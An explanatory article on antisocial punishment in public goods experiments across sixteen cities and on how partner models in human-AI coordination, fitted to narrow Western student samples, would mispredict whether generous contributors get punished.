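# Narrow human samples and the punishment of cooperators: blind spots in AI agents' models of human partners

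## Public goods games, punishment and models of human partners

An artificial agent that shares a task with people has to predict what they will do, sometimes including whether they will hurt it. Suppose that three farmers, and a software agent acting for a fourth, maintain one irrigation channel. Each season, all four decide how much to spend on repairs, and their fields benefit equally, whoever paid. If the agent pays more than anyone else, it has to predict whether any of the other three will respond by spending their own money to make the farmer it represents poorer.

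In some places outside the United States and Western Europe, a good many people pay to punish the most generous member of a group. In experiments with students in those two regions, generous members are mostly safe from punishment, as one would expect if people resent those who shirk. An agent whose model of people came from those experiments would expect generosity to protect people from punishment.

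### The game and its payoffs

Economists study situations like the irrigation channel with the public goods game, which is played with tokens. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four people sit at computers and never learn who the others are. Each receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) describes the same rule as multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it four ways.

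All four then see what each member contributed. In a second stage, each player may assign between 0 and 10 deduction points to each of the others. Each point costs the player who assigns it 1 token and takes 3 tokens from the target. Paying to reduce another player's earnings is known as costly punishment. The same four people play ten rounds.

Write $g_i$ for player $i$'s contribution and $p_{ij}$ for the points that $i$ assigns to $j$. Player $i$'s earnings in one round are then

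$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j - \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ji}$$

or, in words, 20 minus your own contribution, plus 0.4 times the group total, minus the points you assign, minus three times the points you receive.

If all four players contribute everything and nobody punishes, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, whatever the others do. If three players give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. The fourth is a free rider, a player who contributes less than others and still shares in the project.

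Punishment can remove the gain from free riding. In this example, a free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 they would earn by contributing fully. Four deduction points take away those 12 tokens and cost the three givers only 4 tokens in total.

### Punishing free riders and punishing contributors

The rules let players assign deduction points to cooperators as well as free riders. Suppose the agent contributes 20 tokens and three people contribute 10 each. The pot holds 50 tokens and pays 20 to each player, so the agent has 20 and each person has 30. One of the three then assigns the agent 5 points, which leaves the punisher with 25 tokens and the agent with 5. Both have less than before, but the punisher's lead over the agent has doubled from 10 tokens to 20.

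Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter call it punishment of free riding when the target contributed less than the punisher, and antisocial punishment when the target contributed the same amount or more. Punishing an equal contributor counts as antisocial because the target behaved at least as well as the punisher, judging by the punisher's own contribution. These labels are based on what each person contributed and don't identify the punisher's motive.

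This is the standard definition, but other papers define the term differently, which changes what gets counted. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) reserves it for punishment of the group's highest contributors. Earlier work by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter compared each target's contribution with the average of the other three members. Suppose the members of a group give 20, 12, 8 and 8, and one of the two who gave 8 punishes the other. Under the standard definition this is antisocial punishment, because the two gave equally. Under the narrower definition it is not, because the target was far from the top. Compared with the others' average of just over 13, the target was a low contributor, and low contributors are the usual targets of punishment. A figure for "antisocial punishment" may therefore include punishment of people who were not the most generous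 members of their group.

Retaliation overlaps with antisocial punishment but is distinct from it. It is punishment given in response to punishment received, whether or not it reaches the original punisher. The definition includes misdirected punishment because Herrmann and colleagues did not tell players who had punished them, so a player who wanted to retaliate had to guess whom to target.

### What a partner model does

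A partner model predicts what a human partner will do. During training, it is a simulated human that stands in for real people, who are too slow and expensive to practise against for millions of rounds. During play, it is the part of the agent that estimates the partner's next move so that the agent can choose its own.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used one kind of model both to inform agents about human partners and to stand in for humans in tests. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of humans for each of five kitchen layouts and trained models by behaviour cloning, which means fitting a model to copy the actions people took in each recorded situation. They gave the agents a model trained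 on half of the recordings and used a model trained on the other half as the unknown human at test time.

The first model served as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent. That agent then did much better with the stand-in human than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with other AI agents. It also did better with real people on most layouts, though by a smaller margin.

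The other use, giving the cloned model to a planner, went less well. A planner is a program that searches for the best sequence of moves given what it expects its partner to do. The planner did well with the exact model of its partner, but it could do much worse with the model cloned from the other half of the recordings, because the agents got stuck. Both halves came from the same collection of games, so this failure happened without a change of population.

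Carroll and colleagues contrast two kinds of game to explain why a wrong prediction can do so much harm. In a purely competitive game, a planner that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain when the opponent errs; in their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a game with a shared payoff, a planner that counts on a perfect partner loses when the partner errs; it expects 8 points and gets 1. A public goods game with punishment fits neither description, because the players share only some interests and a partner can choose to spend their own earnings to reduce the agent's. *Overcooked* does not allow this, since every delivered soup rewards both cooks equally.

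Both uses are still current. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tests its agents against a cloned human model before trying them with people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a predictor during play. When a soup is ready, for example, the agent predicts that the human will deliver it and starts on the onions for the next pot. With human partners, the full method earned a higher average reward on all five layouts than two reduced variants, one of which had no partner prediction. A partner model need not be a separate component. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), an agent trained to predict the next state of the game came to predict its AI partners' movements well above chance, which suggests that it had also learned a model of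 them.

An agent can be good at a task and still predict its partner poorly. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) measured both skills in pairs of AI agents and found that the strongest planner ranked near the bottom at predicting its partner. Because the agents acted on their predictions, wrong predictions led them to commit too early and lose parts of the task. The partners in this study were machines, but the mechanism does not depend on the partner being a machine.

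In the public goods game, the partner model mainly has to predict how many deduction points the agent will receive at each level of contribution. Under the payoff formula, contributing an extra token costs the agent 0.6, and each point received costs it 3. An agent that maximizes its own earnings therefore gains within the round from contributing another token only if doing so lowers the expected number of points received by more than 0.2. An agent that maximizes the group's earnings must weigh the 0.6 that each extra token adds to the total against the 4 that each assigned point removes (one from the punisher and three from the target). A single point provoked by generosity therefore cancels the benefit of between six and seven contributed tokens. If the model misjudges how much expected punishment changes with contribution, or whether it rises or falls, the agent will contribute the wrong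 amount under either goal.

### The WEIRD label

The slope has to come from data on people, and behavioural scientists have gathered most of their data from a narrow group. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) call this group WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They cite Arnett's finding that about 68% of participants in studies in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from the United States, and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. They judged that experimental economics, which includes research on public goods games, was not much more diverse.

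Henrich and colleagues meant the label "WEIRD" as a warning about generalizing. Researchers would test American students and then write about "people", usually without giving any reason to think that others behave the same way. When Henrich and colleagues reviewed the existing comparative studies, they found that WEIRD participants were often at the far end of the range. They expected humans everywhere to share much of their psychology, but argued that nobody could tell from samples like these which parts were shared. In a commentary the same year, *Most people are not WEIRD*, they urged behavioural scientists to stop doing most of their experiments on Westerners.

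One of Henrich and colleagues' examples, the ultimatum game, comes close to the agent's problem. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Students in industrialized countries often reject offers below about 30%, which looks like punishment of stinginess. In almost half of the small-scale societies in one large project, people also became more willing to reject offers as they became too generous. Undergraduates did not show this pattern, but other researchers found it in Russia and China, and in a weaker form among adults outside universities in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. The results from those three countries are a good reason not to treat the WEIRD category as a divide between the West and everyone else, and Henrich and colleagues also warn against arranging populations along a single scale.

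Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the sampling was badly lopsided but questioned whether such results reveal deep differences between peoples. They suggested that players in different places may simply understand the games differently. A partner model's prediction is wrong under either explanation, but if people are reading the situation differently, the difference might shrink once the agent explains what it is doing.

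### The early picture of punishment

The best-known early results on punishment in public goods games come from Switzerland. Fehr and Gächter's (1999) University of Zurich working paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, reported on 112 students who played in early 1996. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would pay to punish, everyone would foresee this, and the punishment stage would not change contributions. But in groups that stayed together for ten rounds, average contributions were 7.5 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of players contributed all their tokens; in the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishers could expect almost nothing in return, average contributions rose from 3.7 to 11.5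 tokens.

In the opening round, groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment only from the fourth round on.

As one would expect, most of the punishment fell on low contributors. In the fixed groups, players received about 0.4 more punishment points for each token they contributed below the others' average, while each token above it made no detectable difference. (Each point in this experiment cut the target's earnings by a tenth, and the price per point rose as a player assigned more, so these counts do not convert directly into the 3-token points above.) Players occasionally punished high contributors too, and Fehr and Gächter listed five possible reasons in a footnote, ranging from random error to revenge.

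Herrmann and colleagues note that punishment had always raised cooperation in comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe with fixed groups and similar parameters. Some of that agreement may come from the designs. According to a 2019 review, *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, most studies that found an overall benefit gave punished players no way to retaliate, for instance because the groups changed every round. Players in the fixed Swiss groups could retaliate, but without knowing who had punished them, because the screen showed only the total punishment a player received and listed the other members in a new random order each round.

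A partner model fitted to the Swiss students would have predicted that people risk punishment by giving too little but not by giving a lot. Herrmann and colleagues later ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 participant pools around the world, and in some pools participants punished high contributors as much as low ones.

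## The sixteen-city experiment on punishing cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether people in different societies cooperate and punish differently when they face exactly the same situation. Earlier large comparisons had mostly used one-shot bargaining games in small-scale societies, and a game that people play once cannot show whether some groups build up cooperation while others settle into giving little. So the three economists took the repeated public goods game to 16 participant pools in 15 countries. (A participant pool is the group of people from which one experiment site draws its players. Switzerland supplied two, in Zurich and St. Gallen.)

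### How the experiment worked

The economists recruited only undergraduates, 1,120 of them, so that the players would differ as little as possible except in the society they came from. The players were close in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds and usually did not know each other. They played for real money, and a questionnaire afterwards let the economists adjust for remaining differences in background. Matching the players this closely makes the cities easier to compare, but the results strictly apply only to students in those 16 cities, not to the 15 nations as a whole.

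Each group of four stayed together for 20 rounds, ten without punishment and ten with it. Payoffs followed the formula above. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, by Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, describes the order of the two games as random in most pools. But Gächter and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write that the game without punishment always came first.

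If so, any change between the two games combines the effect of punishment with the effects of ten rounds of practice and a fresh start. But the order was the same in every city, so order alone cannot explain why contributions doubled in one city and fell slightly in another.

Members of a group respond to each other, so their decisions are not independent, and many of the statistical tests treat each group as one observation. The 280 groups were spread unevenly, with 38 in Samara, Russia, but only 10 in Melbourne and 11 each in Athens and Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine. The averages for the smaller pools are therefore less precise.

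### Which pools punished contributors

Herrmann and colleagues measured punishment by comparing the punisher's contribution with the target's. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens when the gap was 11 or more. These averages include players who spent nothing. A free rider facing three people who each spent 2.74 tokens would lose about 25 tokens, twice the 12 that free riding gained in the earlier example.

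They then did the same for antisocial punishment, where the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table lists the pools from most to least antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Participant pool | Players | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
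| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
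| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Seven of the eight pools in the lower half of the ranking are in English-speaking countries or in Switzerland, Germany and Denmark, the kind of places where researchers had done most earlier work on punishment. The eighth is Chengdu, China, where students punished contributors less than students in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen did. Athens ranks second, although Greece is a European democracy. The ranking is therefore a problem for anyone who generalizes from WEIRD samples, but it doesn't split neatly into WEIRD pools and the rest.

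Culturally similar societies tended to behave alike. Gächter and colleagues sorted the pools into six cultural regions, mostly following an existing classification based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll. Pools from the same region did not differ significantly in antisocial punishment, except in the Arabic-speaking region, where Muscat and Riyadh did.

The pools differed much less in how they treated free riders. Herrmann and colleagues tested for differences between pools with a separate regression for each kind of punishment, adjusting for the gap between the two contributions, the round and the players' backgrounds. The pools clearly differed in antisocial punishment (chi-squared = 64.9, P < 0.001), but the differences in punishment of free riders fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (chi-squared = 23.1, P = 0.059). When Gächter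 and colleagues compared the six regions instead, the differences in punishment of free riders were just significant (P = 0.048). These results don't show that free riders are treated the same everywhere, but a partner model fitted to Boston would probably make its larger mistakes about contributors.

Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, found that contributing more tokens did not bring more punishment in any city, so the ranking is not a list of places where generosity attracts punishment. The analysis used the experiment's data, which Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2017) made public in *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies*, and compared the punishment people received with the tokens they contributed, regardless of what others gave. In most cities, people who contributed more received less punishment, generally by between 0.05 and 0.10 tokens for each extra token contributed.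 In Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relation.

This is compatible with a lot of antisocial punishment, because whether punishment counts as antisocial depends on what the punisher gave. Where contributions are low, much of it can fall on people who contributed little in absolute terms. Herrmann and colleagues also found that in most pools antisocial punishment was lighter when the target had contributed more. The danger for an agent deciding how much to give in Muscat or Riyadh was therefore that contributing more did not detectably reduce punishment, whereas in Boston it reduced punishment considerably.

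### Contributions with and without punishment

Contributions without punishment did not show which pools would cooperate well later. Melbourne had the lowest average contribution, 4.9 tokens, and Copenhagen the highest, 11.5. Students in Muscat gave 10.0 tokens on average and students in Boston 9.3. Contributions fell over the ten rounds almost everywhere, though Gächter and colleagues report that they were more stable in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat.

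Once players could punish, the gap in average contributions between the most and least cooperative pools grew from 6.6 to 12.3 tokens. Boston's average almost doubled to 18.0 tokens, Muscat's stayed at 9.9, and Athens's fell from 6.4 to 5.7, the lowest of all. Contributions no longer declined over the rounds. They stayed near their first-round level in about half of the pools and rose in the others.

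Gächter and colleagues measured this divergence by breaking down the variation in contributions. Cultural region accounted for 3.9% of it without punishment and 21.3% with punishment. A developer who tested a partner model only on games without punishment could easily conclude that the population hardly matters. A player's group accounted for more of the variation than region in both games (29.3% without punishment and 35.4% with it), so knowing where players come from is a poor substitute for watching how their group behaves.

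In 11 of the 16 pools, punishment raised contributions significantly, though in some of them only at a looser threshold than the usual one. The change was not significant in the other five, but this doesn't show that punishment had no effect there, especially since some cities had few groups. Still, average contributions fell slightly in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat and barely changed in Dnipropetrovsk. When Gächter and colleagues grouped the cities by region, they found no significant change for Athens and Istanbul combined or for Riyadh and Muscat combined, while contributions rose significantly in the other four regions.

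Earnings varied even more than contributions. In the game with punishment, average earnings per round differed by more than 250 percentage points between the best and worst pools. Most of this gap must have come from tokens that players spent on punishment or lost to it, because differences in contributions explain only a small part. Under the payoff formula, an average contribution of 18.0 tokens gives each player 30.8 tokens before any punishment, and an average of 5.7 gives each player 23.4, about a quarter less.

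### Three correlations with antisocial punishment

Herrmann and colleagues linked these differences to antisocial punishment with three Spearman rank correlations across the 16 pools. A Spearman correlation compares how two measures rank the pools. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Pools with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less on average in the game with punishment (correlation −0.90). They also tended to have a smaller proportional gain from adding punishment to the game (−0.76). The second correlation is more informative in one respect, because it accounts for how cooperative each pool was before punishment was added. A pool that gave little in both games would have a low average but not necessarily a small gain.

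The exact values depend on how one averages antisocial punishment. Using the order of the pools in the table above, antisocial punishment has a correlation of about −0.78 with contributions and about −0.88 with the proportional gain. The published figures must therefore use slightly different averages, but the relationship is strong in both cases.

The remaining correlation, −0.87, is between antisocial punishment and how much low contributors raised their contributions after being punished. For each pool, Herrmann and colleagues took players who had given less than their group's average and estimated how much they raised their contribution in the next round for each punishment point they had received. The increase was smaller in pools with more antisocial punishment. The estimate was positive in all but one pool, but significantly so in only 11.

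Herrmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Where contributors also get punished, low contributors may not avoid punishment by giving more, so they have less reason to change. People in some places may also feel less ashamed when others punish them for giving little. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody recorded what players expected or felt when they saw their deductions.

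Fu and Putterman (2018), in *When is punishment harmful to cooperation?*, reanalyzed the same data to find out which punishments discourage people from contributing. Players did not know who had punished them, so they could not tell whether the punisher had given more or less than they had, but they did know whether they had given more or less than the group average. Fu and Putterman found that comparing the target's contribution with the group average predicted harm better than comparing it with the punisher's. They call punishment "perverse" if the target gave at least the group average, whatever the punisher gave.

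In *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, an online supplement, Fu and Putterman report how players changed their contributions from one round to the next. In Boston, players below the group average gave about 1.7 tokens more in the next round for every token that others had spent on punishing them. In Athens, they gave about 0.3 more. Punishment probably doesn't explain all of this increase, since players who give unusually little in one round tend to give more in the next anyway. But a gap remained after Fu and Putterman adjusted for whether a player had been among the highest or lowest contributors in the group, with estimates of 0.93 tokens in the eight least antisocial pools and 0.33 in the eight most antisocial ones.

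In the pool-by-pool estimates, which lack that adjustment, punishing low contributors had a significant positive effect in every city, not just in 11. Herrmann and colleagues' remark that punishment had no disciplinary effect in some pools therefore depends on the statistical method, although the effect was much weaker in some pools than in others with either method.

In the eight most antisocial pools, players who had contributed at or above the average cut their next contribution by about 0.24 tokens for each token of punishment, after the same adjustment. In the eight least antisocial pools, the estimated cut was half as large and not distinguishable from zero. Punishment also did less to raise low contributors' contributions in the most antisocial pools.

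These correlations do not seem to depend on defining antisocial punishment by comparing targets with their punishers. When Fu and Putterman used the perverse share of punishment instead of the antisocial share, the relation with contributions looked much the same, with a slightly looser fit. The two shares had a correlation of 0.93 across the pools.

The other doubt is that some pools may have offered more chances to punish antisocially. Fu and Putterman looked at cases where the target had given less than the group average but at least as much as the potential punisher. Such cases made up 11.8% of all opportunities to punish in the eight most antisocial pools and 5.8% in the others, so the doubt has some basis. But players in the most antisocial pools also punished in a larger share of these cases, 28.5% against 16.5%, so they were more willing to punish in the same kind of situation.

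These results don't establish that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. Both were measured over the same ten rounds, and each can lead to the other. The participant pools that later punished contributors most also tended to give less in the first round with punishment, before anyone could have reacted to a deduction. Participants may have correctly expected the punishment, or something else may have made those groups both less cooperative and more punitive. The correlations are also between cities, so they don't show that the students in Athens who gave little were the ones who punished contributors.

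### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for causes outside the laboratory, using two measures of the societies their players lived in. The measure of civic norms comes from the World Values Survey, in which people rate how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they are not entitled to, or dodge fares on public transport, all forms of free riding. On the 10-point scale, 10 means "never justified". Scores for the countries in the experiment ran from 6.91 to 9.79, nearly the whole range found in 81 countries.

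The other measure is an index of the rule of law, which combines information on crime, contract enforcement, the police and the courts. In theory it runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment scored between −1.23 and 1.96.

The reasoning was that people who strongly disapprove of free riding should punish free riders harder and have little reason to punish contributors. Where people trust the police and courts to enforce rules fairly, they should be less inclined to take revenge themselves. Students would have absorbed these attitudes growing up, even if they had never evaded a tax.

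The economists tested this with Tobit regressions, a method for outcomes that cannot fall below zero. A Tobit model treats each decision as the result of an underlying inclination to punish, which produces deduction points only when it is above zero. The regressions adjusted for the round, the players' backgrounds and the contributions of everyone in the group.

With both measures in the statistical model, antisocial punishment was lower where civic norms were stronger (a coefficient of −0.740) and where the rule of law was stronger (−0.618), both significant at the 5% level. Stronger civic norms were also associated with harsher punishment of free riders (0.371), but the rule of law had no detectable relation to it.

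Other things being equal, the inclination to punish antisocially is about 2.1 points lower in the country with the highest civic-norms score in the experiment than in the country with the lowest. It is about 2.0 points lower in the country with the strongest rule of law than in the country with the weakest. These are differences in underlying inclination, so the differences in the points players actually assign are smaller. The model's unexplained variation has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so two students from the same country could differ far more than the average students of two countries.

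### What sixteen cities can show about causes

The regression for antisocial punishment uses 19,850 decisions, but each national score takes only one value per country, so the experiment has at most 15 data points on how behaviour varies with the rule of law. Adding another hundred students in Samara would improve the estimate of how students there behave without adding information about that relationship.

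Herrmann and colleagues assumed that the groups were independent of each other when they calculated their margins of error. But groups in the same city share a university, a country and anything else about the place that affects how people play, so the published margins for the two national measures are probably too small. The 15 countries are not fully independent either. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine have a long common history, and a feature that all three inherited from it would count as three separate confirmations of any theory it fit.

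Another difficulty is that national characteristics are correlated with one another. In other regressions by Herrmann and colleagues, antisocial punishment was strongly related to how individualist or collectivist a society is, according to a widely used index. They suggest that people in collectivist societies might see the strangers in the laboratory as outsiders and retaliate more readily when punished by them. Bryson and colleagues point to gross domestic product, which is higher where antisocial punishment is lower. With 15 countries, a regression has little power to separate the effects of wealth, courts, civic attitudes and individualism. Researchers have continued to propose explanations, and in a review, Molho (2024) makes a first attempt to fit the "plethora" of proposed social, ecological and cultural factors together.

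Bryson and colleagues also ask about the direction of causation. Weak courts might lead people to settle scores themselves, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest. But a population that punishes its most helpful members might find it harder to build good courts or grow rich, or some other factor might produce both the punishment and the weak courts. Gächter and colleagues also write that their analysis by cultural region cannot explain where the differences come from.

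A partner model can predict punishment without including its causes. In principle, a developer could adjust the model's predictions to a country's scores for civic norms and the rule of law. But when there are about as many plausible national indicators as there are countries, some will fit well by luck. The only real check is to predict punishment in countries that were not used to choose the indicators, and the sixteen-city experiment has no data from such countries.

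## Why people punish those who contribute

The scores for civic norms and the rule of law describe whole countries, but a player who assigns deduction points is reacting to three other people. Researchers have proposed several motives for antisocial punishment, which matter for prediction because they lead players to punish different people at different times. A player who wants revenge must have been hurt first, while one who resents generosity may punish a stranger in the first round.

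### Revenge for earlier punishment

Suppose a free rider loses 9 tokens to punishment and wants to retaliate against whoever was responsible. Punishment is anonymous, but high contributors are the most likely to punish free riders, so the most generous member of the group is an obvious suspect. An agent that contributes a lot and never punishes could therefore lose tokens for a punishment that another player imposed.

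Herrmann and colleagues tested for revenge by checking whether players punished contributors more after receiving more punishment in the previous round. The regression adjusted for the contributions of the punisher and the target. The relation was positive and highly significant across all the pools combined. When the pools were analysed separately, 15 of the 16 had a positive relation. It was highly significant in seven of them (P < 0.01), weakly significant in two and not significant in six. The remaining pool had a negative relation that was not significant. The economists concluded that revenge was a likely explanation in most pools.

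*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) disputes this by looking at which pools had the significant results. The relation was significant at the 5% level in only two of the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul. It was significant in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where players rarely punished contributors. Small samples may partly explain the lack of significance in the other six high-punishment pools, but the Boston and Nottingham pools were small too. The regression also measures how much antisocial punishment rises with punishment received, not how much of the total is revenge. Revenge could explain much of the small amount in Boston but little of the large amount in Athens.

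The Haifa researchers then ran their own experiment with 192 students, using the same payoffs. In one version, 72 students stayed in fixed groups of four for six rounds with punishment. In the other, 120 students never met the same person twice, so they could not retaliate against someone who had punished them. Players spent about as much on antisocial punishment in both versions (P = 0.11 for the difference), although there should have been less of it among the strangers if it were mainly revenge. Punishment received in one round also did not predict punishment of contributors in the next. With only 18 fixed groups and five sessions of strangers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Some students may also have taken out their anger on people who had done nothing to them, which would still be retaliation in the broad sense.

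Games that people play only once are a better test of the revenge explanation, because players have no earlier punishment to avenge. In *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (2009), Gächter and Herrmann studied such games in four cities in Russia and Switzerland and still found large cultural differences in antisocial punishment. Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, analyzed the decisions of 265 of these players and found that 60 had punished antisocially, so revenge for past punishment cannot fully explain the behavior. Some of the 60 may have been punishing people they expected to punish them, since everyone decides at the same moment.

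### When punishment is unreliable

People may also react more angrily to a punishment that seems out of proportion. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, had 320 participants from 41 countries play a public goods game online in groups of four, with 10 money units each per round. In the control groups, each unit spent on punishment always took 3 units from the target. In the other groups, the computer drew the amount at random, with an average of 3. The range was 2 to 4 units in the mildest version and 0 to 6 in the noisiest.

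Average spending on antisocial punishment more than doubled, from 0.42 units in the control groups to 0.93 in the noisiest ones (P = 0.013). Players also contributed less, and their average earnings per round fell from 10.1 units to 5.6. Noise was much more weakly related to the punishment of free riders, and players in the noisy groups punished the worst free riders less often.

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that people who suffer an undeserved loss become angry and spiteful, which leads to more undeserved losses. They did not design the experiment to test this. Players who had received more punishment in the previous round punished more, but the coefficients were almost the same for antisocial punishment (0.032) and for punishment of free riders (0.033). If players were mainly targeting the people they suspected of punishing them, the relation would probably be stronger for punishment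 of high contributors.

The Haifa researchers found a similar pattern in the data from Zurich, where players punished nobody in 73% of cases when they had not been punished in the previous round, but in only 47% when they had. After being punished, players were 14 percentage points more likely to punish only contributors and 10 points more likely to punish only free riders. So some of what looks like revenge may be a general readiness to punish after being punished.

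The noise experiment is also a reason for an agent not to treat antisocial punishment as a fixed trait of a population. If the players in the different versions were otherwise alike, changing one rule doubled such punishment.

### Resentment of generous players

Low contributors may punish a generous player because they feel that player has made everyone else look bad. Psychologists call this do-gooder derogation. Seeing someone give more is enough to trigger it, even without any earlier punishment, and the natural target is whoever gave the most. It cannot explain why people punish others who gave the same amount as them.

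Groups of four are poorly suited to studying this because few players can be above average without being the highest, so Kuběna and colleagues used groups of twelve. Their 118 players, mostly science students in Prague, formed ten groups and played six rounds with punishment and six without. The experimenters shuffled the players after every round so that nobody could hold a grudge against a particular person.

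Overall, players who contributed more received less punishment (a rank correlation of −0.67). But among contributions in the top quarter of a group, punishment rose with contribution (0.25). The highest contributors received an average of 0.31 penalty marks per round, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. When the highest contribution was far above the rest, these averages rose to 0.47 and 0.19. Players ranked around ninth out of twelve, counting from the lowest contributor, were punished least. The top contributors were still punished much less than the free riders, as the average across all players was 1.64 marks.

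This U-shaped pattern appeared in eight of the ten groups, and a minority of players produced it. By the study's narrower definition, 25 of the 118 players ever punished antisocially, and 15 of them punished a top contributor at least once. They tended to contribute less than everyone else, but they often punished low contributors too, so they were not defending other free riders. Kuběna and colleagues think these players envied people who behaved very differently from themselves, but could not rule out blind revenge against those most likely to have punished them.

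Andrews estimated a single slope for each of the sixteen cities, which would not show a similar rise at the top if there were one. Andrews also found that, except in Riyadh and Muscat, players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish someone who gave all 20 than players who gave 10 to 19 were. This is equally consistent with resentment and revenge.

### Enforcing conformity

Perhaps some players have an idea of the usual contribution and punish anyone who gives more or less than that. If so, a generous agent would be most likely to be punished where generosity is rare.

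Some players certainly punish in both directions. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorted players by whom they punished over the whole game. In Boston, 41% never punished, 45% punished only people who gave less than they did, 10% punished in both directions, and 4% punished only contributors. In Athens, 55% punished in both directions. The Haifa researchers call these players "norm-keepers", but the name assumes a motive. The classification compares each target's contribution with the punisher's, not with the majority's, and it would also put an angry person who punishes widely in this group.

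*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested conformity more directly by controlling what the majority did. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 points and the cooperator lost 10. Participants could then spend 1 to 3 points to take 10 to 30 from their partner.

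The 544 participants in the first experiment met a new partner in each of 25 scored rounds. A computer program made the partners' choices. For some participants 60% of partners cooperated, and for others 40% did. Participants knew in advance which behavior would be more common. Defectors were more likely to punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment, when most partners cooperated (P = 0.001), although the effect was small. If people punish to enforce conformity, defectors should instead punish cooperators more often when most partners defect. The researchers had separated out a general tendency to punish, which they estimated from how often people punished after both players had cooperated.

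A second experiment, with 495 participants, gave the same result (P = 0.027). Partners in this experiment could not punish, which rules out revenge for punishment. A desire for relative gain doesn't explain the result either, since the payoffs were the same whatever the majority did. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when most people cooperate, so a cooperator who makes the defector look bad attracts more hostility. This supports the resentment account, but nobody measured embarrassment.

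A 60% majority is not a strong norm, and a two-player game may put less pressure on people to conform than a group project. The result also seems to conflict with the correlation across the sixteen cities, but Philippsen and colleagues point out that antisocial punishment may have caused the low cooperation there.

### Rank and relative gain

People who care about being ahead of others will sometimes pay to make them poorer. To do this, they need to know what everyone earns, and their choices should depend on the price of punishment.

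In *Homo homini lupus?*, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) argue that competition for status drives antisocial punishment. Raihani and Bshary's 2019 review, *Punishment*, similarly concludes that people often punish to equalize positions or raise their own rather than to deter cheating. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* reports that participants in India punished partners who had stolen from them as well as partners who had not, and interprets this as a sign that people were asserting dominance.

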